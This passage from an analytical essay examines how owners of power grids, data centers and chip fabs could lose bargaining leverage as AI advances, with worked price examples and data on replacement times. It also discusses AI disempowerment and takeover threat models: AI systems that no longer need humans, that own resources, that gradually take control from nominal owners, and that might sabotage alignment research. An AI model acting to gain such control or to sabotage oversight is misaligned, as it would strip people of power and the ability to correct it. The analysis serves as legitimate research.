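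Humanity as a whole could end up worse off than before AI even while AI systems still benefit from people's help. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models people and AI as two parties dividing the world's resources. Suppose people need 30% to live as well as they did before AI. If the AI could achieve 60% of its full output without them, it would give up as much as 40% to keep their help, so people could get the 30% they need. If it could achieve 80% alone, it would give up at most 20%, which is less than people need, although the AI would still lose a fifth of its output without them.

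These figures are based on the assumptions that the AI doesn't care about people and that people can't hurt it. If people can hurt it, they have a second kind of leverage that lasts after the AI becomes independent, since an AI with its own power plants may still give people something to avoid sabotage. Mohseni assumes that this leverage shrinks too, because the same damage is a smaller share of a more capable AI's output. Mohseni also assumes that AI will become independent, but new tasks for people might keep appearing.

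### Who would own the replacements

Suppose the grid owner refuses to supply the business, and robots build it a new plant. If the business owns the plant, it no longer depends on the grid owner. If another power company owns it, the business still depends on a supplier. As with the two rival grids earlier, the price stays near 10 while both have spare capacity, but if the old grid shuts down, the new owner can ask for 55. Building a replacement ends the current owner's leverage, but owning something that others need is still an advantage.

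The robots that build replacement power plants would also have owners. If one company owned all of them, it could refuse to lend them, and the chokepoint would move from electricity to construction. How long the company kept that power would depend largely on how quickly robots could build more robots and on whether it sold any.

Cotra suggests that AI companies might take over their suppliers' work, which would leave leverage more concentrated and in the hands of the suppliers' former customers. An AI company with its own mines, fabs, power plants and robots would face no veto from other owners, while households and governments might depend on it for nearly everything. Mohseni similarly argues that if AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, everyone else will bargain with whoever controls it.

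AI systems might also own the new plants. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, suggests that they could pool money through digital banking and cryptocurrencies and form very large corporations. Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib have proposed giving AI systems the right to make contracts and hold property, so that people and AI systems can profit from repeated trade. Their argument does not cover the most capable systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans." An owner who has just lost a customer may not care whether a rival firm or an AI system built the replacement, but it matters a great deal to everyone else, because no human owner could refuse anything to an AI system that owned its power plants, fabs and robots.

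### What a foreseen end does to bargaining now

Owners who can see their leverage running out have reason to use it before it goes. Political scientists have studied the same problem between states. Because war destroys things, there should always be some peaceful settlement that both sides prefer, and Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) offers several reasons why states fight anyway. One is that a state that is growing stronger can't commit itself to restraint later. Once it is strong it will be tempted to demand more, whatever it said before, and no court will stop it. Its rival can foresee this and may attack while it still has the advantage. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" more than it fears being attacked.

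Fearon argues that in 1914 German and Austrian leaders feared Russia's growing army. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon thinks this made Germany more willing to risk war, though he doesn't claim that it alone caused the First World War.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large a shift in power has to be to cause a war. Suppose two very patient states are dividing something worth 100, a war would destroy 20, and the rising state would have a 30% chance of winning if they fought now. The declining state can expect 70% of the remaining 80 by fighting, or 56. If it waits and the rising state's chance grows to 50%, the rising state can demand half of 80, or 40. That leaves the declining state with 60, so it waits. If the rising state's chance will grow to 60%, waiting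 leaves the declining state with only 52, so it fights. With these costs, the declining state fights if it expects its rival's chance of winning to rise by more than 25 percentage points.

Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022), people played a two-stage bargaining game in which the chance of winning a fight shifted towards one side. They fought less often when the shift was smaller.

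An owner's equivalent of going to war could be an actual shutdown, or a deliberate attempt to wreck the customer's half-built replacement. But the same problem also affects peaceful bargaining. Suppose the grid owner can now charge 45 a day above the ordinary price of 10, and the extra amount halves every year as the business builds its own generators. If the owner charges as much as it can each year, the extra payments add up to about 90 over ten years. (These are daily amounts, so 90 stands for 90 × 365, or about 33,000.) The business offers to pay the same total in a gentler way, as an extra 9 a day for ten years:

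| Year | Business's fallback | Extra the owner can insist on | Extra promised | Extra paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 45 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 45 | 22.5 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 67.5 | 11.3 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 78.8 | 5.6 | 9 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 84.4 | 2.8 | 9 | 2.8 |
| 6–10 | 87.2 rising to 89.8 | 2.7 in total | 45 in total | 2.7 in total |

If no court enforces the promise, the business keeps it for three years, because refusing to pay would cost more than paying. After that it renegotiates, and the owner ends up with about 38 of the promised 90. The owner would do much better to demand the 90 now.

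The same applies to non-monetary terms. Suppose that instead of the extra 9 the owner wants the inspectors from the earlier example, who cost the business 5 a day. The business would accept them through year four. In year five it would reopen the deal, because the inspectors would cost it more than the extra 2.8 the owner could then demand, and the owner could keep them only by charging less than the ordinary price. An owner who wants a lasting concession should therefore ask for something the business can't take back, such as the publication of safety records.

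This assumes that nobody enforces the bargain. If both sides were companies in a country with working courts, the business would have to pay the 9 a day for ten years, as under any long-term power contract. Declining leverage is most dangerous for owners who face a government that can change the law or an AI system that doesn't answer to courts.

The two sides may be able to bargain over the decline in the owners' leverage. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) shows that in a model where both sides are fully informed, shifts in power never cause war if states can negotiate over what makes them powerful. A grid owner might ask for shares in the replacement plant, or for a limit on how fast the business builds. The owner can partly enforce a limit on building without outside help, since a power plant is hard to hide and the owner can cut the supply before the plant is finished. A limit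 on software that makes each chip do more work would be much harder to check.

Conceding gradually is also risky. In a 1996 paper on bargaining over things that are themselves a source of power, Fearon finds that states make a series of concessions. These can lead to a stable balance, but if small gains in resources bring large gains in strength, the weaker side ends up with almost nothing. A fab owner whose chips help a customer design its own fab could be in that position, because each profitable sale makes the customer a little less dependent on the next one.

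AI might also make promises easier to keep. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that AI agents could serve as commitment devices, carrying out an agreement automatically under complicated conditions. The owner would have to be sure that the business couldn't retrain or replace the agent. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers whether the United States could credibly promise not to trample its adversaries if AI gave it a decisive advantage. The promise would be hard to make credible if the adversaries were very confident that the United States would gain that advantage and use it against them, though technical breakthroughs might make it possible. Reassurance is more likely to work if they are unsure.

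Cotra and Lee disagree so widely that owners have good reason to be unsure. Cotra also expects a period in which people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain and nobody can tell how replaceable they are. An owner who believes Lee might sign a 20-year deal and expect the customer to honor it, while one who believes Cotra would want payment up front. A customer who agreed with Cotra might prefer to stall.

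## The view that owners keep the title and lose control

An owner can lose its veto even if nobody builds a replacement for what it owns. Suppose a company lets AI systems run its power plant because they do the job better and more cheaply than its staff, and after a few years the staff have left. The company still has title, meaning legal ownership, and still collects the income. But it may no longer have much control, meaning the practical power to decide what the plant does and to switch it off. Nobody at the company could run the plant without the AI systems, or tell whether they were running it well.

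Writers on gradual disempowerment think this could happen to most owners and governments. In their argument, people would hand over one decision after another, usually for a good reason, and AI systems would not need to plot against anyone.

### Why institutions have served people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why economies and states serve people as well as they do. The first is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting. The second, which they think matters more, is that economies and states haven't been able to work without people. You can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and you can pay for it because you do something useful too. Workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%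 of it.

If AI systems did the work, money would no longer go mainly to workers, and states would need their citizens less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with "rentier states," which live on oil money or similar income and can ignore their taxpayers. Holmes similarly argued that elites would stop needing citizens, but Kulveit and colleagues think the elites could lose influence as well.

On this view, owners lose control because of competition. A firm that lets AI systems choose its investments and suppliers can act faster than one where a person has to approve everything. Close supervision may not keep owners in control, since AI systems could do too much work, too quickly, for people to follow. Firms that insist on it would lose business to those that don't. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* makes the stronger claim that this loss of control will happen by default, even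 if each AI system does what its user and developer want.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while machines still needed people to repair them, owners would keep staff who understood their plants.

### Rich people with little say

Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild outcome that they call relative disempowerment. The economy grows quickly, and people stay wealthy because they own shares or receive government payments, so their living standards needn't fall. But over time AI systems make more of the decisions and control more of the resources. Eventually almost all economic activity might serve AI operations, such as building huge computing facilities for purposes that mean nothing to people.

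Suppose your investments earn 100 a year in an economy whose total income is 1,000. Later they earn 500 in an economy of 100,000. Your investment income is five times higher, but your share of total income has dropped from 10% to 0.5%, so you have much less influence over what anyone builds.

In the harsher outcome, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and firms stop making things that people need, because other customers pay more. Government payments might protect people, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that the payments would also give the state leverage over those who depend on them.

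But owners with a small share of income could still have a veto if they control something like the only power line to a data center. So defenders of this view have to show that owners would lose the ability to shut off what they own, as well as their share of spending.

In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, pictured a small group who legally own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times bigger than today's, but who produce nothing and don't decide what happens in it. He compares them to a "useless head of state" and doubts that others would go on respecting their property. But he calls this one of the fuzzier parts of the story and admits that people might go on collecting a small rent forever. He expects the danger to come late, when growth has made some basic resource, perhaps land or power, scarce again. A power shortage would raise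 the price of a plant owner's electricity, but it would also give others more reason to take the plant.

### The landowners who missed the factories

Duvenaud cites the English aristocracy as a precedent. Before the Industrial Revolution it owned the land and had the political connections, and it could see what the new entrepreneurs were doing, but most of the new wealth still went to other people.

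Others who make this comparison give several reasons, one of which is that the valuable kind of capital changed from farmland to factories, canals and railways. A landowner knew little about manufacturing and had to compete with other landowners, so the rent he could charge a factory owner was far less than the site was worth to the factory. Someone who owns the power plants of 2026 might likewise keep them all while the AI-run economy gets its electricity elsewhere.

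Owners would find it difficult to remedy this by buying a share of everything when the economy is changing quickly. Growth tends to come from a few new industries, and from young firms that expand with their own profits instead of outside money. Index funds mostly hold established companies. Replying to Davidson, Duvenaud noted that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

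Existing owners can gradually lose much of the economy even if they capture most of the gains from growth. Suppose each round of growth is so large that the old wealth hardly counts, and the owners capture 99% of the gains each time. They have about 90% of the economy after ten rounds and half after 69. If they capture only 90% of the gains, they have less than half after seven rounds. Faster growth makes each round shorter, so these losses come sooner. This assumes that owners never win back any of their lost share, though good investment advice might let them do so.

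The last reason is that shareholders have to rely on managers. Shareholders already know much less than managers do about what goes on inside a company, and they usually step in only to prevent a disaster. If the managers were AI systems quicker and better informed than any shareholder, they would be even harder to judge.

### How the landowners actually fared

Economic historians agree that the landowners lost their dominance. Doepke and Zilibotti (2008), in *Occupational Choice and the Spirit of Capitalism*, say that industrialists, mostly from the middle class, replaced them as the leading economic group. This is surprising, because when borrowing is difficult, people who are already rich should be the first to profit from a new technology. Doepke and Zilibotti suggest that the two classes had raised their children differently. Artisans and merchants taught patience and hard work because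 their trades rewarded them, while families who lived on rent taught their children to enjoy leisure. Patience became valuable once there were factories to build.

If they are right, the precedent is less worrying for owners who have AI advisers. An heir who would rather hunt foxes can leave the investing to a system that never gets bored. (Doepke and Zilibotti's theory also predicts that the industrialists' grandchildren will pick up the same expensive tastes, as many did.)

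Losing dominance didn't make the aristocrats poor. Duvenaud believes they ended up a little poorer in absolute terms. Bond and Morton's *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* examines what hereditary peers left when they died, using records for 3,074 of the 4,014 peers who died in that period. The peers remained rich. Their wealth fell substantially, but only after the First World War, long after the factories arrived. Their fortunes followed those of other rich people, whose share of British wealth shrank over the twentieth century.

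Bond and Morton also found no link between the peers' wealth and the price of farmland. That finding should carry less weight, because their figures leave out land held in legal settlements, including much of the land that mattered most to the families. They also study British peers, who faced no revolution in those years and did better than aristocrats in France and Russia. Many British families still sold land, and by one estimate about a quarter of England changed hands between 1917 and 1921.

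Britain's landowners lost political power faster than they lost money. According to The New York Review of Books, 394 of the 652 members of the House of Commons in 1880 came from the nobility or gentry, but between the wars barely a tenth came from the landed interest. The peers' wealth began to fall only after the First World War, so many landowning families had probably lost their seats while they were still about as rich as ever. This part of the comparison best supports Kulveit and colleagues, though the landowners lost their seats to other people and not to their own managers.

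One objection is that the aristocrats never acted as a bloc. Landowners had different interests, and they didn't always want to keep the peasants out of power. Some built factories and profited, and some came to care more about other people's welfare than about their class's position. So the decline of the aristocracy may not show what a determined group of owners could do. But the owners of power plants aren't a bloc either, so they may act much as the aristocrats did. If each of them gains by hiring AI managers, all of them may do it, even those who would have preferred that nobody did.

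### What Davidson and his critics disagree about

Kulveit, Duvenaud and David Krueger, who helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied to Davidson's claim that leaders would keep their power "absent misalignment."

Kulveit, commenting on *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, argued that people can keep formal power after losing actual control. For example, Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from officials who collected customs for the king in the thirteenth century. The king then had a lot of say in what they collected and could spend the money. The authority still collects taxes in the king's name, but he now has little to do with it. Kulveit expects AI systems that work for an institution to serve its interests rather than those of the person nominally in charge, who often serves the institution more than controls it.

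Another participant objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was beheaded, Louis XVI was beheaded too, and later kings gave up power partly because they had seen this happen. By this argument, AI systems would first have to seize power by force somewhere, which is closer to an ordinary takeover than to a gradual loss of control.

Davidson asked why a government's AI systems would serve the state rather than its leaders, and why those leaders wouldn't foresee the problem and change the systems' goals. Kulveit had already partly answered this by arguing that AI systems that obeyed a president personally would turn a republic into something like a dictatorship, which both officials and citizens would resist. Similarly, a power company's directors may well want AI managers that serve the company rather than its chairman. Such managers would honor supply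 contracts even if the chairman wanted to cut off a customer to make a political point.

They also disagreed about how much owners would depend on the law. Davidson had argued that people would live on income from capital, which AI systems could invest for them. Kulveit replied that this relies on the state to enforce property rights. Davidson asked why people would rely on the state any more than they do now. Duvenaud answered that someone who loses her savings today can earn wages, whereas a pensioner who loses his pension may go hungry. An owner in an AI-run economy is like the pensioner, unless the owner can fight back by refusing to supply something.

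Davidson accepted that people would do almost none of the work and make almost none of the decisions. He saw nothing wrong with this, because an owner could compete by letting AI systems make as much money as possible without supervision, then spend it however he liked. Krueger thought owners would accept worse terms. Somebody might agree to give an AI system full control after a hundred years in return for being rich and powerful until then. Owners who refused such deals might fall behind those who accepted them, and have nothing left to protect by the time it mattered.

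Davidson replied that this story involves misalignment, since an owner with a faithful AI system could hand control to it without losing anything. Krueger said it didn't, but he also expected safety to reduce performance a lot. Companies might then know how to build faithful systems and still use less faithful ones because their rivals did. Earlier in the exchange, Krueger had warned that people might come to believe in handing power to AI as fast as possible. Davidson had agreed that ordinary competition could push them that way, and that the result would be disastrous if the AI was misaligned enough.

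Krueger also doubted that leaders would coordinate. They might all see that a deal would make them better off and still fail to agree on one, because there is no clearly correct way to divide the gains. The even split in the grid example is open to the same objection. Davidson had partly answered this by pointing out that there are few leaders, but he also raised another obstacle to his own view. One country's AI system can't be sure that another country's will keep a promise without inspecting how developers trained it, and the other country may refuse the inspection for fear of giving away secrets.

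Davidson still argues that if people lose influence slowly, they can see it happening and respond. He also doubts that AI systems would stay moderately unfaithful for long, because millions of AI researchers would be working on the problem. They would either fix it or turn out to be sabotaging the work, which would be a more familiar kind of disaster. He concedes that the problem might still persist.

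### What would settle it

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. Temporary delegation and dependence don't count. A power company that lets AI systems run its grid has therefore lost control for good only if it couldn't take the grid back without losses it would be unwilling to accept.

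Kulveit and his co-authors would have to show that overruling AI systems becomes expensive enough for owners to lose control, and that owners who can see the cost rising would let it rise. Davidson complains that they rarely give concrete cases, and without one it is hard to judge how strongly competition would push an owner to give up control. Kulveit's group does suggest things to measure, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the amount of money the systems spend unsupervised. But a high number wouldn't prove much, since an owner might accept an AI system's advice 99 times out of 100 because the advice is good. It would be more useful to know whether rejecting the advice the other time costs the owner 1% of profits or half of them.

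Davidson would have to show that owners can get AI advisers that tell them the truth, and that they would listen. He considers the possibility that companies will stop selling truthful systems because those systems make the companies look bad, but he thinks it is unlikely. Still, a small utility would probably have to take whatever AI system was on sale.

The people who sell AI may gain the control that owners lose. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025), an economist at Oxford, suggests that the pressing question is who controls the people who control AI. He explores a scenario he calls a tail risk, in which a few AI companies absorb much of the economy, including energy and logistics. They could then cause the equivalent of a national strike in any country by cutting off its access to their systems. Power companies would lose control in this scenario too, but to the people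 who run the AI companies.

### Stopping a plant and running it without AI

Owners of power plants, data centers and chip factories already depend on automation. On large grids, software calculates every few minutes how much each power station should generate, and automatic controls correct small imbalances within seconds. Engineers in a control room supervise these systems and can order a station to shut down or cut power to a district. For now, the programs follow rules that other engineers wrote and can check, so the job is quite different from supervising a system whose reasons nobody can follow.

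Anyone who can cut a data center's power can easily stop it, but no staff could assign work to its tens of thousands of chips by hand. The owner can therefore easily refuse service to everyone at once, but needs the software to stay in business.

Fabs are also highly automated, but the Samsung dispute suggests they still need people. A fab owner today has more reason to worry about losing workers than about losing control to software, though that would change if the fab ran without workers. Cotra's missing map of which tasks people still do would help show how close each industry is to that point.

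An owner's leverage may depend more on what it would lose by running without AI than on who is allowed to shut the AI down. In the grid example, the business makes 100 a day with power from the grid and nothing without it, and it pays the grid's owner 55. Now suppose AI systems run the grid, and the owner can cut off the business only by shutting them down, perhaps because the business supplies the AI. The owner would then also lose the 70 a day it earns from other customers.

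Together the two sides now make 170 a day, and neither makes anything if they can't agree. An even split gives each of them 85. The owner already gets 70 from other customers, so the business pays only 15. The business still needs the grid and the owner can still cut the power, but doing so would now also lose the owner the 70 from other customers, so the price has fallen by almost three-quarters. If the other customers paid 100, the business would get its power for free.

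Suppose instead that the owner has kept enough trained crews to run the grid poorly by hand and save 50 of the 70. With 50 to fall back on, the owner gets 110 of the 170, so the business pays 40. The crews are worth 25 a day to the owner even if they never take over.

An owner with that much to gain would presumably keep the crews, unless a rival grid has spare capacity. In that case the price is about 10 whether the owner has crews or not, and letting them go saves money. If the rival later closes or sells out, the owner becomes the only supplier, but by then it may have nobody who knows how to run the grid.

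## How long it takes today to replace a power supply, a data center or a fab

The grid example assumed that the business needed 300 days to build its own power plant, a number chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy. An American company that lost its grid supply in late 2026 would probably need about two years to replace it, and one that lost its chip supplier would need longer.

### Waiting for a connection

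Few places have more than one grid, so a customer cut off by the local grid can't switch to a rival. It can move its work to a place with spare power or make its own electricity.

Moving to a new power plant or data center usually means waiting in a queue for a grid connection. Before connecting one, the grid operator's engineers have to work out how it would change the flow of power and whether the lines need upgrading. According to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, the median American power plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Advanced Energy United's *Generator Interconnection Progress Report* (2026) gives a median of 60 months for 2025. The wait may now be getting shorter. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) gives a median of 5.5 years for plants that started up in 2025 and 4.8 years for those that started up in the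 first half of 2026.

Developers cause some of the delay themselves. Because they don't know which utility will answer first, they file speculative requests with several. This slows everyone down and gives developers a reason to file more. In mid-2024 one Ohio utility had requests from data centers and other large users for 35 gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts (MW), about the output of a large nuclear reactor. In 68% of cases the developer didn't control the land, according to *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025).

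The medians cover only plants that got built, and they include the time for permits, financing and construction. A desperate customer with money might therefore build faster. But it might also take much longer, since connecting a data center can take as long as seven years, according to Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid*. In August 2026 the governor of Texas paused all new data center connections. Requests there had reached about 474 GW, more than five times the state's record demand, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

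### Turbines and transformers

A customer that wants its own large power plant faces a different queue, for the turbine. Most new plants of this kind burn natural gas, and the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a gas turbine at almost five years in 2025, up from about two in 2021. The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* (2026) adds that buyers of smaller turbines wait 18 to 36 months.

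The order book at GE Vernova, one of the three big turbine makers, has kept growing. In July 2026 the company was already taking reservations for 2031, according to Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*. By October it expected to end the year with at least 130 GW of gas equipment under contract, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Stromhunger* (2026). In December its chief executive said that by the end of 2027 the company would in effect have no turbines left to sell for delivery before 2033, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* (2026). Chief executives have an incentive to tell investors that demand is strong, but Wood Mackenzie's count also indicates strong demand, though the firm expects waits to start falling by 2027 as new factory capacity opens.

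Turbine makers could have expanded faster, but they have reasons not to. GE shipped more than 60 GW of turbines in 2001, just before orders collapsed, and in some years between 2017 and 2022 it made less than 10 GW. Pandey and his co-authors think the memory of those busts explains much of the industry's caution. The blades are also a problem, because they have to survive extreme heat and only four Western companies make them. Those companies are much smaller than their customers and would suffer most if they expanded and the AI boom then ended.

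Transformers, which raise or lower the voltage of electricity, hold up projects even when power is available. In mid-2025, the average wait was 128 weeks for large transformers and 144 weeks for the type that connects a power plant to the grid, according to a Wood Mackenzie survey cited in National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials* (2026). Only one company in the United States makes the special steel for transformer cores. By early 2026, the wait for transformers that connect power plants to the grid had passed 160 weeks, according to Energy News Beat's *It Can Take Three Years to Replace a Giant Grid Transformer*. Dunlop's *Transformer shortages are straining America’s power grid* (2026) cites PwC analysts who put the longest waits at four years.

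Like a fab, a company that makes turbines or transformers can stop a customer from expanding, but it can't shut down the machines the customer already runs, which last for decades.

A single buyer can shorten the wait by paying more. Some companies ordered turbines without having anywhere to put them and now sell their places in the queue. In one such sale, which didn't add to the number of turbines being made, the buyer paid 16% more than the original price, or 46% more with all costs included, to get a turbine within about two years.

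### Making power on the site

AI companies increasingly avoid both queues with on-site power, which comes from generators beside the data center instead of the public grid. Most of these generators run on natural gas. Elon Musk's xAI set the pattern at its first large data center in Memphis, where it rented turbines small enough to travel by truck and had power within months.

Someone who can't find generators to rent has to order them. At the end of 2025, turbines adapted from jet engines cost $1,700 to $2,000 per kilowatt and took 18 to 36 months to arrive, but crews could install one in two to four weeks. Large piston engines cost about the same and arrived in 15 to 24 months, though the heavier ones could take another ten months to install. Fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, can also be installed within weeks but cost $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt. These figures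 come from Pandey and colleagues, who note that buyers mostly choose whatever they can get on time. A customer that lost its grid supply today without preparation would probably wait between 15 months and three years.

Rented turbines could cut the wait to weeks, but only for a small customer. A 1 GW data center would need more than 60 turbines of the size xAI rented, not counting spares, and the rental companies would need to have that many idle.

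On-site power costs more than grid power mainly because a private plant has no other plants to back it up. The American grid works about 99.93% of the time, or all but roughly six hours a year. To get near that, an owner has to buy more generators than the site normally needs. One Texas site with 1.4 GW of computing equipment is getting 2.3 GW of engines. Much of the difference covers cooling on hot days, and 10% to 17% covers breakdowns and maintenance. AI training also makes the load swing several times a second, which can wear out a turbine's shaft, so owners add batteries or heavy spinning machines to smooth it.

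Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) estimate in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* that a power plant for 1 GW of computing costs about $5 billion. They say an AI company can earn that back in 20 days, because selling access to its models can bring in $100 billion a year per gigawatt. This is probably the most favorable way to count. By the earlier estimate of Pandey and his co-authors, a firm that only rents out the computers earned $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt at the end of 2025, so it would need five or six months of revenue to cover the plant. Either way, the extra cost of on-site power is small next to the cost of waiting.

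On-site power mostly changes whom a data center depends on. A gas supplier can cut off the data center about as fast as a grid can, unless the data center stores fuel or has a second pipeline. A site without a pipeline also has to wait for one. Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico was supposed to get its gas in August 2026, but the pipeline had no approved route by the end of that month, and Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027. The project had already switched from turbines to fuel cells after trouble over its air permit, and in August the state's supreme court put the new permit proceeding on hold. On-site plants also need transformers and switchgear, as well as pipe welders and electricians, whom data center builders are already competing for.

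A data center powered by solar panels and batteries would not need a gas supplier. The developer Crusoe has run a small Nevada data center this way since June 2025, with the grid as backup, and reported that power was available 99.2% of the time over seven months. At that rate a site would be down for about 70 hours a year. Nobody has run a gigawatt-scale data center this way off the grid.

How much on-site power will get built is in dispute. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published both of these reports, counts 75 GW of binding equipment orders, but expects only about 3 GW of American computing to be running on such power by the end of 2026. The American grid added 53 GW of generating capacity in 2025. SemiAnalysis forecasts that well over half of new American data centers will use on-site power from 2028. Tim Hade, an executive at the energy company Voltus, thinks that timeline is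 a fantasy, according to Latitude Media's *A major fault line runs through the data center debate*. He expects data centers to get connected to the grid sooner by agreeing to use less power when supply is short. Both companies have a commercial interest in their forecasts, since SemiAnalysis sells data on the equipment market and Voltus pays customers to cut their use.

Even a modest amount of on-site generation would matter for bargaining. Many owners plan to connect to the grid later and keep their generators as backup, as xAI has done at Memphis. Because they can use that backup during a dispute, it lowers the price a grid owner can get. Other sites are doing without backup. To save money, Microsoft built a site in Atlanta with no backup generators or batteries for its AI chips, because the local grid is so reliable. If the grid owner cut that site off, the chips would stop at once.

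### Building a data center

A tenant that loses its data center when all the others are full has to wait for somebody to build one. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, estimates that a large project takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These figures leave out finding the land and planning, so a company starting from nothing would take longer.

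The building itself can go up much faster. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, had its first 147 MW running in 13 months. At its second Memphis site, xAI started with an existing warehouse and installed about 200 MW of cooling in under six months, a stage that took 15 months at Abilene, according to SemiAnalysis (2025). A data center also needs power, though, and satellite pictures of the Memphis site showed no substation. A normal data center takes roughly two years to build and a large transformer takes longer than that to arrive, so developers now order the electrical equipment before they have a customer, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026).

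### What a year's delay is worth

The Carnegie paper also models the cost of delay for a 100 MW American data center with a working life of twelve years and a total value of roughly $10 billion. Starting one year late lowers that value by about $550 million, or 5.5%. Revenue that arrives later is worth less, money already spent sits idle, and an AI company that trains its models later may lose customers to rivals. Doubling the price of electricity for the site's whole life would cost less, about $441 million.

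The $550 million is the most that the data center's owner should pay to avoid waiting a year, so it is also the most that anyone able to cause the delay could demand. Suppose the site is ready except for one thing, and the only company that can provide it this year would lose nothing by agreeing. An even split would give that company $275 million, however little the thing costs to make. A power company in this position could permanently double its price, and the customer would still be better off paying than waiting. A small party can also cause a delay. In Texas, a developer building a private gas pipeline can't force anyone to sell it a right of way, so one landowner who refuses can make it take another route.

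A supplier can demand less if the buyer has a faster alternative. If another supplier could deliver in three months, the first could ask for at most $178 million, the model's figure for a three-month delay. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative, because companies keep most of the relevant numbers private.

The estimate applies to a site that hasn't opened. Its owner usually hasn't paid for the chips yet, since they arrive last, and still gets twelve years of revenue once the site opens. Cutting off power to a running site costs the owner much more. In the same model, a new, full 100 MW site takes in nearly $200 million a month, so a year without power would lose it about $2.4 billion in revenue. It would save its electricity bill, less than 5% of that, but its chips would keep aging. By this estimate, a supplier has about four times as much leverage over a running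 data center as over one that hasn't opened.

### Why a fab takes longest

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and started volume production there at the end of 2024. It postponed the opening, blaming a shortage of people who could install the machines, and sent technicians from Taiwan. Its first fab in Japan, which makes older kinds of chip, went from groundbreaking to volume production in less than three years. TSMC already knew how to make these chips. A customer that TSMC refused to supply would have to start without that knowledge, or persuade one of the few other companies that have some of it to help.

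A finished fab is not much use until enough of its chips work. Engineers raise the share that work, called the yield, by finding out which of the many hundreds of manufacturing steps is causing defects. A wafer (the silicon disc on which a fab makes chips) takes about three months to go through all the steps. Eight rounds of corrections, each depending on the results of the one before, would take two years, though engineers can usually shorten this by testing some steps separately and running several experiments at once. Intel, which had led the industry for decades and had plenty of money, planned to make one generation of chips in volume around 2016 but did not manage it until 2019, largely because of poor yields.

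The supply of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML sells, also limits how fast an advanced fab can be replaced. These machines print the finest patterns on a chip with light of a very short wavelength. ASML sold 44 of them in 2024, and it depends on a single German company, Zeiss, for the mirrors. Intel, TSMC and Samsung all invested in ASML in 2012 to speed up the technology, which was already years late, and chips made with it reached the market around 2019. Nobody knows how long it would take to develop a replacement if ASML refused to sell. Machines already in use would keep printing chips for as long as their owners could get parts and service.

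AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of memory chips stacked so that data can move in and out quickly. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it in quantity. Despite its experience with ordinary memory, Samsung reportedly needed more than a year to get one version past Nvidia's tests. A new memory fab takes two or three years to build.

Advanced packaging, which mounts the processor and its memory together on one base, is the easiest of these stages to expand. TSMC does most of it and roughly doubled its capacity in 2024, though buyers still wanted more.

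Moving a chip design to another company's fab can take a year or more, because engineers have to refit it to that company's manufacturing process. Samsung and Intel both make advanced chips, but a customer can switch to them only if they have capacity to spare.

Money helps with many of these problems, because a company can use it to buy more machines, hire better engineers and outbid other customers for existing capacity. But it can't get a wafer through the fab in a week, however much it spends, and it can't get experience that only a rival's staff have unless it hires them. A new fab also needs power. The first phase of TSMC's Arizona plant alone will draw 200 MW, so a company replacing its chip supplier may also have to wait for a grid connection.

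### Which refusal costs most

The company with 100 chips, which was adding 60 a year and losing 10 to failure, can be used to compare how much each refusal would reduce output.

If its power goes off for two years, it loses everything it planned to earn in that time, about 110,000. If every fab refuses to supply it for four years, it keeps its working chips, but the gap between its planned and actual number of chips grows by 60 a year. It loses about 175,000 in earnings over those four years, and more before it catches up. If every transformer maker refuses to supply it, it can replace failed chips but not open new sites, so the gap grows by 50 chips a year.

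The table assumes that every supplier in a layer refuses at the same time. The last two columns account for equipment that keeps working, but not for stopgaps such as rented generators or spare capacity elsewhere. The replacement times for chips, memory and packaging are rougher estimates than the others.

| Layer | Replacement time | Stockpile or stopgap | Alternative suppliers | Lost in first year | Lost until replaced |
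|---|---|---|---|---|---|
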